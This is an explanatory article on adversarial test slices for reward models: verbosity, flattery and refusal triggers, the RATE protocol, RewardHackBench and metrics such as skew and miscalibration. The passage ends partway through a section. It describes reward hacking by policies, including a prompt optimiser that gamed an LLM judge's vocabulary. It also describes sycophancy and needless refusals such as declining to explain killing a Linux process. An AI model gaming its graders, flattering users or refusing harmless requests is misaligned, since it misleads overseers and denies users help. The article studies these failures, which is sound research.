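# Adversarial slices for reward models: test sets built on verbosity, flattery and refusal templates

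## Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect the answer's quality. Chatbot developers use this score in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every answer that a language model writes during training. However, the reward model learns from a limited set of human choices, and if the better answers in that set also tended to be longer or friendlier, it may reward length or friendliness rather than quality. An adversarial slice is a small test set for finding such errors. In a typical item, the worse of two answers has a feature that the reward model may wrongly reward, such as padding, praise of the user or a stock refusal. The model passes if it still scores the better answer higher.

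Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. In this last step, the language model is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

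### Preference data

Reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a labeller preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built an early large collection of these pairs for the task of summarising Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the posts' own authors, and asked hired labellers to pick the better of two. Their public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), collected comparisons faster by having labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*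 (2026), the labels now usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

A preference label records which answer won but not why. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often only the better of those offered and may be wrong. Even when labellers rate how strongly they prefer an answer, developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or a loss before training. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the researchers in the summarisation project agreed among themselves on 73%, so a second person would have reversed roughly a quarter of the labels.

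Most of the trouble arises because preference labels don't record why an answer won. If longer answers usually win because they contain more facts, the same labels fit both a reward model that responds to facts and one that responds to word count. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a larger sample does not resolve this ambiguity, since many reward functions explain the same preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that length would have less effect on judgements of quality.

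Labellers may also prefer the wrong responses. Lambert lists verbosity and sycophancy (agreeing with or validating the user at the expense of accuracy) among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model. He considers verbosity easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

### From pairs to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, links these scores to preferences:

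$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer to the second. If the first scores 2.0 and the second 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3.0 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the labellers' choices. It minimises a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller preferred the second, and the second case produces the larger correction. The loss does not measure truth or usefulness. Any feature that helps predict the labellers' choices lowers it, whether that feature is accuracy or a cheerful opening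 line.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also imply 73%. Lamparth and colleagues note that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, which may vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore means little by itself, and tests of reward models compare answers to the same prompt.

### Scalar reward models and LLM judges

Many studies that test scalar reward models also test LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The judge receives a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and then picks one answer or declares a tie.

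A scalar reward model learns its standard of quality from labelled pairs and returns only a number, while a judge applies written criteria that whoever writes the prompt can add to. The MT-Bench prompt, for example, tells the judge to disregard the length of the answers and the order in which they appear, though judges may not follow such instructions. Developers cannot instruct a scalar reward model in this way, so to correct it they have to change its training data or adjust its scores. Lambert reports that judges have tended to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-modelling benchmarks.

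Developers often train reward models on labels supplied by judges. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the resulting reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

### How the score steers a language model

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

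Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its usual form the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

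Here D is the set of training prompts and π is the policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's; it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

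Lamparth and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If one answer scores a single point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The size of a scoring error therefore matters as well as its direction, and two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

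Best-of-N has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the number of draws limits how far it can move. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that the divergence cannot exceed ln N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws. Best-of-N can only return answers that the starting model wrote. Reinforcement learning typically moves further, and can make an answer common even if the starting model would almost never have produced it.

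### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the learned score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Wang and colleagues cite a narrower, formal definition under which true quality has to fall. Wahi also counts cases in which quality stays the same, and describes one from a production system. An optimiser had revised the system's prompt, and the new prompt adopted vocabulary favoured by the LLM judge that graded the system's explanations. The pass rate for those explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at its real task, identifying defects, did not change.

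Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward learns to earn high scores even on new prompts, but the score is a faulty measure of how good its responses are.

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all the answers that developers check and still lead to this result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with one prompt and three answers. Answer A has a true quality of 0.9 and answer B has 0.6, and the starting model gives each of them 49% of the time. Answer C has a true quality of 0.4 and is given 2% of the time, but it contains a lot of a spurious feature that the reward model counts along with quality. The reward model scores A at 0.62, B at 0.48 and C at 0.64.

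If a tester draws pairs of different answers from the starting model, nearly all pair A with B, which the reward model ranks correctly, so its accuracy over all such pairs is 92%. Best-of-N selection on the same numbers gives the following results.

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that C is the answer returned | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
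| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |

The score rises with each row of the table. Quality improves at first, because selection favours A over B, then falls below its starting level as C appears among the candidates more often. The penalised objective behaves similarly. Its best policy gives answer C about 4% of the time when β is 0.1 and about 69% when β is 0.005. Both methods favour high scores, and C's mistaken score is the highest, so they exploit the reward model's weakness without representing it.

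Lamparth and colleagues name two sets of answers. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test the reward model. The policy-induced distribution is what the policy writes after it has been optimised against that reward model. Average accuracy measures performance on the audit distribution, where C is rare.

A policy can exploit only some of a reward model's errors. Wahi gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting on its scores does no harm. Harm comes from errors that rank bad answers above good ones, and it comes soonest when a policy can produce those bad answers easily, as a language model can with padding, praise and apology.

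### Slices and triggers

Answers like C are rare, so an adversarial slice includes them on purpose. Its designers choose a surface feature and either attach it to the worse of two answers or add it to an answer while changing nothing else. Researchers seldom use the term "adversarial slice" and instead write about counterfactual pairs, hacked pairs or adversarial subsets. Here, "slice" covers all of these, and "trigger" means the surface feature.

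Three triggers have drawn much of the attention: verbosity, flattery and the refusal template, which is stock wording for declining a request. In an invented example that shows all three, a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | No. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, which is toxic. |
| Padded | Many people wonder about this when they clean a bathroom, and there are several things to bear in mind with household products. In short, the answer is no. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, which is toxic, so, all things considered, it is best not to mix the two. |
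| Flattering | What a smart question, and how careful of you to ask! No. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, which is toxic. |
| Refusing | I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about mixing chemicals. |

The padded and flattering versions contain the same warning as the plain one and no further information, so a reward model that scores them clearly higher is rewarding the trigger. To test for a more serious error, a designer can plant a falsehood in the padded or flattering version and check whether it still scores at least as high as the plain one. Flattery, meaning praise for the user, is one form of sycophancy. Another would be telling a user who believes the mixture is safe that he is right.

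The refusing version withholds a warning that the user needs. This is a needless refusal, or over-refusal, because the model could have answered the request safely. Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, apparently because of the verb.

Length, praise and refusal are each appropriate in some settings. A user who asks for a full explanation should get a longer answer, a beginner may welcome encouragement, and a request for help with poisoning someone calls for a refusal. A high score for an answer with one of these triggers counts as an error only where the trigger adds nothing the prompt called for, so the designers of a slice have to choose prompts and write answer pairs accordingly.

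## How adversarial slices are built and scored

The easiest way to check whether a reward model rewards length is to compare its average scores for long and short answers, but this also measures the effect of every other difference between the two groups. Adversarial slices are meant to avoid this problem by comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the trigger. Such pairs are hard to write, and each way of writing them has a different shortcoming.

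### Why a correlation is not enough

A hypothetical reward model ignores length and gives 2 points to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. In one collection, 80% of the long answers are correct but only 40% of the short ones. The long answers then average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.8, so a developer who compares the averages will conclude that length adds 0.8 points when it adds nothing. A larger collection would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

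Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed measuring a causal effect instead, namely how much the score would change if an answer gained the feature and stayed the same in every other respect. They write the average treatment effect as

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

where y(1) is the answer with the feature and y(0) is the same answer without it. Datasets normally contain only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other.

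Adding padding to plain answers may change the score by a different amount than removing it from padded ones, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. A slice that only adds a trigger doesn't measure the effect of removing it. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a removal test that keeps the rejected answer of a preference pair fixed and neutralises surface features of the preferred answer, such as formatting, verbosity or stock phrases. The test counts a flip if the preferred answer now scores below the rejected one. If the preferred answer scored higher before the change, a flip means that its surface features had decided the comparison.

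### From a trigger to a matched pair

A designer chooses a trigger, then looks for prompts on which it adds nothing of value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for sycophancy by generating 100 questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", because a chatbot has little to agree with when the user has expressed no view. They tested for vagueness with questions about research on language processing, where the reader needs specifics.

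The base answer can come from a person, a language model or an existing dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructing it to respond in the most helpful way. The designer then adds the trigger by having the whole answer rewritten or by inserting a phrase. This produces a matched pair, two answers to the same prompt that differ only in the trigger or in a planted flaw, as far as the designer can manage.

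Most of the difficulty is that changing one feature of an answer can change others too. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate verbosity with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and a longer version of it. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a reward model that scores it higher may be rewarding the extra facts. Flattery raises a similar problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the scores of sycophantic answers with those of answers that correct the user, and cautions that the gap may partly reflect the encouraging style in which a model wrote the sycophantic ones. A reward model that gives higher scores for warmth, but not for agreement, would show the same gap.

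A slice needs human labels when the way it was built doesn't determine which answer is better. A designer who plants a falsehood in one answer already knows the other is better. If she only adds padding or praise, she may think the plain answer is better, but people could disagree on some prompts, so the reward model is scored against their choices.

A designer can also select pairs instead of writing them. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a slice of 1,000 pairs drawn from about 140,000 human preferences on a public chatbot-comparison site. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person who compared them chose the shorter one. The answers contain no marks of artificial rewriting, but they may also differ in accuracy, tone and much else. The selection also relies on one person's choice for each pair. A second person would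 often choose differently, so the slice probably includes some pairs in which the longer answer was better.

### Rewriting twice: the RATE protocol

Language models can write the second version of an answer cheaply, but they tend to change more than the instruction asks for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while making another change. A reward model may then prefer the rewritten answer for its spelling.

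Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice and discard the original. For a verbosity slice, a language model first lengthens a plain answer and then shortens the lengthened version. The designer compares the scores of these two rewritten answers:

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

Here Re(y, 1) is the answer rewritten to include the trigger, and the second term is that version rewritten again to remove it. The rewriting model produced both answers, so both have its clean spelling and typical phrasing.

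A reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review that opened with a vowel and contained many jumbled words. GPT-4o rewrote the review to open with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel and kept the correct spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both spelled correctly, shows that the vowel has no effect.

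Reber and colleagues repeated this over a large set of reviews, having misspelled words only in reviews that opened with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, both the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite comparison showed a growing penalty for opening with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, because length should have almost no effect on its output. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. The comparison of averages showed a strong effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate gradually fell below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

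The method also changed the results for real reward models. On several of the best-scoring public models of the time, comparing averages showed much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues concluded that the apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. They also tested a reward model designed to be less biased towards length than an earlier one, and found the improvement smaller than it had seemed.

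The proof that double rewriting works rests on two assumptions. The rewriting model's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the trigger is present. Spelling corrections plausibly meet both conditions, but added facts do not, because a model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one. The difference therefore survives both rewrites. For verbosity, the protocol measures the effect of length together with the effect of whatever a language model adds when asked to write more. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective test of whether a rewrite changed only its target, and that someone has to read the answers and judge.

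Even so, rewriting twice is better than rewriting once, and not all researchers do it. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini restyle 300 preferred answers on helpfulness, mathematics and safety without changing the facts. A scorer meant to measure how well an answer fits its prompt favoured the original over the restyled version in up to 87.7% of pairs. Only the restyled answers had passed through GPT-4o-mini, so the scorer could have been responding partly to traces of rewriting rather than to style.

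### Planting a flaw at equal length

When a rewrite changes only tone or length, human raters have to decide which answer is better. Another technique makes one answer worse on purpose while trying to keep everything else the same, including length. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used it in *HARVE* to build RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories. They call the better answer in each pair "gold" and the worse one "hacked".

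Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the gold answers, starting from model-written examples and existing legal test sets. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. They checked that the gold answer was correct, and that the rewritten one had the intended flaw, had no unrelated ones and was not obviously worse. They could accept a pair, send it back for revision or reject it.

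The hacked answers in this part average 1.01 times the word count of the gold ones, so a reward model cannot do well or badly on it simply by favouring longer answers. This figure excludes the other 419 pairs, which Liu and colleagues took from LLMBar, a test of whether evaluators can tell when an answer follows its instructions. In many of these pairs, the worse answer is a fluent response to a slightly different question.

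However, holding length equal has a drawback, because a writer who adds something to an answer must remove something else. In the example pair that Liu and colleagues print, a tenant asks how to fight an eviction, including what procedural steps to take. The gold answer tells the tenant to file a timely response, attend hearings and seek legal aid. The hacked answer cites an unsupported court case, which is the intended flaw, but it also omits those three pieces of advice. A reward model could prefer the gold answer because it is more complete, without detecting the unsupported citation.

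Answers with equal word counts can also differ in token count. In the 18 training pairs with made-up sources, the hacked answers were on average 43.7 tokens longer by one reward model's tokenizer, probably because legal citations break into many small pieces. Only one of the 18 pairs matched to within five tokens. In hedge stripping, the hacked answer drops words such as "likely" and "generally" and presents its conclusions as certain. Those pairs matched much more closely, with 17 of 20 within five tokens.

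### Inserting a fixed phrase

Attaching the same phrase to an otherwise unchanged answer gives the tightest control. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* with the words "Sure, here is the response:". They call the phrase sycophantic, although it neither praises the user nor agrees with anything the user has said. It is better understood as an arbitrary cue that sounds cooperative.

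Yang and colleagues added the phrase to the training data as well as the test set. They started with a language model they had trained to use it in 80% of its messages. They then added the phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a public set of human preferences, and trained reward models on the result. At these rates, when only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test set, they added the phrase to 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones, so that it no longer helped to predict the better answer.

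A standard reward model trained on the original data chose the preferred answer in 70.6% of test pairs. When the training and test data contained the planted phrase, its accuracy fell to 59.2%. Its average accuracy on four other datasets fell from 59.7% to 53.9%. A reward model that Yang and colleagues designed to ignore such cues lost only 1.7 points on the first test and 1.1 on the others.

The larger drop suggests that the standard model relied heavily on the phrase. If Yang and colleagues added the phrase to each test answer independently, exactly one answer has it in 42% of pairs, and in half of those it is the worse answer. A reward model that always preferred the answer with the phrase in these pairs, and kept its former accuracy in the rest, would score about 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower, so relying on the phrase may also have led it to learn less about content.

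Because the researchers created this bias themselves, they know exactly what caused the drop, which is rarely true of a bias found in an existing reward model. The test shows that a reward model will learn a strong but useless cue under ordinary training, and it allows a fair comparison of training methods. But because the bias is artificial, developers cannot use the test to find out whether a reward model trained on real preferences rewards praise or padding.

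### Skew, miscalibration and gold preference

Once the pairs exist, the designer scores both answers in each and records which one the reward model favours. Bharadwaj and colleagues use two rates. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the answer with the trigger. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the scorer's choice differs from that of the human majority. For N pairs,

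$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

where mᵢ is 1 if the scorer prefers the answer with the trigger in pair i and 0 if it does not, and hᵢ records the human majority's choice in the same way.

Suppose a designer has ten pairs, each with a plain answer and a padded one.

| Pairs | Reward model prefers | People prefer | Same choice? |
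|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Padded | Padded | Yes |
| 4–7 | Padded | Plain | No |
| 8 | Plain | Padded | No |
| 9–10 | Plain | Plain | Yes |

The reward model scores the padded answer higher in seven of the ten pairs, so its skew is 70%. People prefer the padded answer in four, so the human skew is 40%. The model's ranking differs from the human preference in five pairs (4 to 8), so the miscalibration rate is 50%.

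A high skew rate is not an error in itself, because people sometimes prefer the longer answer. A reward model that matched people perfectly here would have the human skew of 40%. But a model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them. A second reward model that preferred the padded answer only in pairs 4 to 7 would also have a skew of 40%, yet it would disagree with people on eight of the ten pairs.

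Liu and colleagues use a third measure, the gold-preference rate, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer above the worse one. They count a tie as a failure. A reward model that chose at random would score about 50%. If human majorities decided which answer was gold, and there were no ties, the gold-preference rate would be 100% minus the miscalibration rate. In the legal part of RewardHackBench, however, legal experts decide which answer is gold, so a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences could agree with those users and still score poorly.

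None of these rates measures the size of an error. A reward model fails a pair whether it scores the padded answer 0.01 points higher or 3 points higher, although the larger error would influence a policy far more. Reber and colleagues report average score differences, and *DynaCF* records changes in margin as well as flips, so both retain some of this information.

### Five features, compared with human choices

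Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the first two rates to length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature and had GPT-4o write all the pairs, following the RATE protocol. For length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer, then shorter, and to change nothing else.

The study tested four open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. It also tested three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people judged each pair, and each could choose either answer or a tie. For four of the features, these were paid online workers in the United States and Britain. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge, so the people labelling those pairs knew what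 the study was about.

The table gives the averages for the four reward models.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Reward models' miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human rate | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

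Bharadwaj and colleagues do not state the miscalibration rate for length in their text, so the table gives a limit calculated from the other entries and their average of 39.4% over all five features.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher nearly twice as often as people preferred it, and the jargon-heavy answer more than twice as often. They scored the list-formatted answer higher about nine times in ten, but people preferred it about as often, making list formatting the feature on which the models agreed best with people. Without human labels, a designer could easily have reported it as the models' worst bias.

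On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to that of people. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. The two kinds of scorer should therefore not be treated as interchangeable, and a developer who replaces human labels with a judge's could introduce a bias that the human labels did not have. The judges also differed greatly from people on length and vagueness. All three judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

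The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. This is only a little better than chance, since a scorer that ignored the answers would disagree with people on 50% of pairs if people chose each answer half the time. On jargon, the reward models did no better than chance. Two scorers that independently picked the jargon-heavy answer in 47.5% and 20.9% of pairs would disagree on about 49%, and the reward models' miscalibration rate was above 50%.

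Part of the disagreement probably comes from the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among their raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. After excluding ties and three-way splits, they had 85 to 98 pairs for each feature. Average agreement ranged from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness, and was 74.1% for sycophancy. Three raters choosing between the two answers by coin toss would average 75% on this scale, or a few points less if they sometimes chose a tie. On length and sycophancy, then, the raters agreed about individual pairs no more than chance would predict.

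Disagreement among raters distorts the miscalibration rates more than the skew rates. If raters have a weak general preference for shorter answers but seldom agree on a particular pair, the average over many pairs can still reveal the preference, while the majority vote on any one pair is mostly noise. The averages are also imprecise, since with about 90 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of around ten percentage points. The 26-point gap between reward models and people on length is well outside that margin, but small differences, such as the one on sycophancy, are not.

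### Biases in the training data

The same researchers looked for the source of these biases in the reward models' training data. They counted how often each feature appeared in the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could therefore lower its training loss a little by rewarding either feature.

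Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of a feature one answer in each test pair had than the other, and correlated this difference with the human choice and with a reward model's choice. A correlation of +1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. The average over the five features was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for reward-model labels. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The change of sign seems more important than the ratio, because people slightly disfavoured the features on average and the reward models favoured them.

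Some evidence suggests that training data caused these biases, but it is incomplete. The imbalance for jargon in the training data is small, and the reward models' skew towards jargon was more than double the human one. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that training amplifies slight patterns in the data. However, for length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation between the feature and human choices was much the same in the training sample as on the test pairs. People usually preferred the shorter answer on the test pairs, so if the training sample was similar, the reward models could not have learned a simple preference for length from it. The counts from the training data also show only correlations. Answers with lists may have won because they were better organised or more complete, and only a matched pair can show whether the list itself made the difference. To reduce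 the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues later retrained the reward models on extra preference pairs in which they had added the feature to the rejected answer.

### Results on RewardHackBench

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They used some of the legal pairs to develop a method for editing reward models and reported results on the remaining 967 pairs, 548 legal and 419 from LLMBar. Average gold-preference rates ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, so even the weakest model did much better than chance overall.

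The averages hide large differences between types of flaw. The table covers seven of the eight legal subcategories, each with 62 to 70 test pairs.

| Flaw in the hacked answer | Lowest rate among the eight models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cites made-up cases | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Adds heavier legal phrasing | 60.9% | 87.0% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Reverses who must prove the case | 87.1% | 100% |
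| Bends its reasoning towards the user's wishes | 51.4% | 98.6% |
| Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 64.3% | 98.6% |
| Drops appropriate caveats ("hedge stripping") | 21.4% | 77.1% |

Hedge stripping produced the worst single result. GRM-Llama-3.2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, scored the careful answer above the overconfident one in only 15 of 70 pairs, or 21.4%. Another model scored 40%, and none exceeded 77.1%. Length probably doesn't explain these results, because the two answers in each pair are closely matched in length. The reward models may have learned to favour a confident tone, which could be what many users prefer. The benchmark counts the careful version as better because a lawyer should not present a likely outcome as certain, so it tests a professional standard that may be absent from general preference data. Liu and colleagues group hedge stripping with sycophancy,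 but the stripped answers need not flatter or agree with the user.

The same model scored the real answer above the disclaimers in 98.6% of pairs, tying the best result for that flaw. Disclaimers are the closest thing to a refusal template in the legal part of the benchmark, and all eight models usually scored them below a proper answer. But a reward model that marked down every refusal would also pass this test, so a full refusal slice needs both prompts that should be refused and prompts that should not.

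Larger models were not reliably better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%. The larger model rejected made-up cases 98.4% of the time but preferred the complete legal test to the incomplete one in only 61.4% of pairs. A developer could not tell from its average alone which of these errors a policy trained on it was likely to exploit.

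## Four views of what a failed slice shows

A reward model fails a pair when it scores a padded answer above a plain one, but researchers disagree about why such failures happen and how much they matter. The shortcut view is that the reward model has learned to reward a feature people do not value. The rater view is that it has accurately learned what its human raters rewarded, and the fault lies in their choices. The information view is that the feature often comes with something useful, so the slice may count correct preferences as failures. The optimisation view is that a test on a fixed set of answers cannot show what a policy will exploit when it trains against the reward model.

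Depending on which view they accept, a developer could retrain the reward model on new pairs, find better raters, correct the slice, or set the slice aside and test a trained policy. The wrong response could waste effort or make the reward model worse.

### One result, several explanations

In a toy example with invented numbers, a reward model scores each answer as its quality plus 0.3 times its length in units of 50 words. The plain answer has a quality of 1.0 and a length of 1, so it scores 1.3. A designer pads it to a length of 3, which makes it tedious and lowers its quality to 0.8. The padded answer scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher and fails the pair.

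The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap of 0.4 points into a 60% preference for the padded answer. Human raters who give length the same weight as the reward model does also choose the padded answer 60% of the time, while those who give length no weight notice only its lower quality and choose it 45% of the time.

The designer may also have misjudged the padded answer's quality. If the added text raised it to 1.3, raters with no length weight would choose that answer 57% of the time. A reward model with a length weight of only 0.05 would then score the two answers at 1.05 and 1.45, the same gap of 0.4 points.

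| View | Reward model's length weight | Raters' length weight | Quality of padded answer | Reward model's preference for padded answer | Raters' preference for padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 60% | 45% |
| Rater | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 60% | 60% |
| Information | 0.05 | 0 | 1.3 | 60% | 57% |

A slice measures only the reward model's preference, which is 60% in every row. The table omits the optimisation view because it concerns what happens after the test, whichever of these explanations is correct.

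### The shortcut view

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models use length as a stand-in for thoroughness and jargon as a stand-in for quality. Suppose each extra unit of length in the toy model's training data came with 0.3 points of completeness that the reward model could not detect directly. A reward model that added 0.3 points per unit of length would then predict the raters' choices as accurately as one that detected completeness, even though the raters never cared about length. The shortcut causes errors only when an answer's length doesn't match its completeness, as in a padded answer.

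If this view is right, people comparing matched pairs should reject the padded answers that the reward model prefers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this pattern for length and jargon. Their reward models preferred the longer or more jargon-heavy answer about twice as often as people did.

The view also implies that developers can repair a reward model without changing the raters' standards, by adding training pairs in which the feature does not indicate the better answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on such pairs, and average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. But they had added the feature to the losing answer in every new pair, so the reward models may have learned to penalize the feature rather than to score quality more accurately.

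*One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in all the reward models it examined, but the direction varied. An older model favoured long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favoured concise wrong answers over correct ones. If reward models simply copied a human taste for long answers, their errors should mostly favour long answers too.

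One weakness of the comparison with people is that those who judge a slice are seldom the ones who labelled the training data. The Skywork collection combines several preference datasets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited new raters for most of their matched pairs. They also suggest that a feature may be more noticeable when little else differs between two answers.

In their results for jargon, the training labels slightly favoured it, the new raters mostly rejected it, and the reward models preferred it at a rate closer to that of the training labels. The jargon-heavy answers in the training data may have won for other reasons, but some of what looks like a shortcut could accurately reflect choices that other people made under other conditions.

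### The rater view

The argument for the rater view starts from the training loss. If raters choose the padded answer 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the padded answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, above the plain one, as in the toy model. A reward model that preferred the plain answer would pass the slice but fit its training labels worse. More labels from the same raters or a larger reward model would only bring the gap closer to 0.4.

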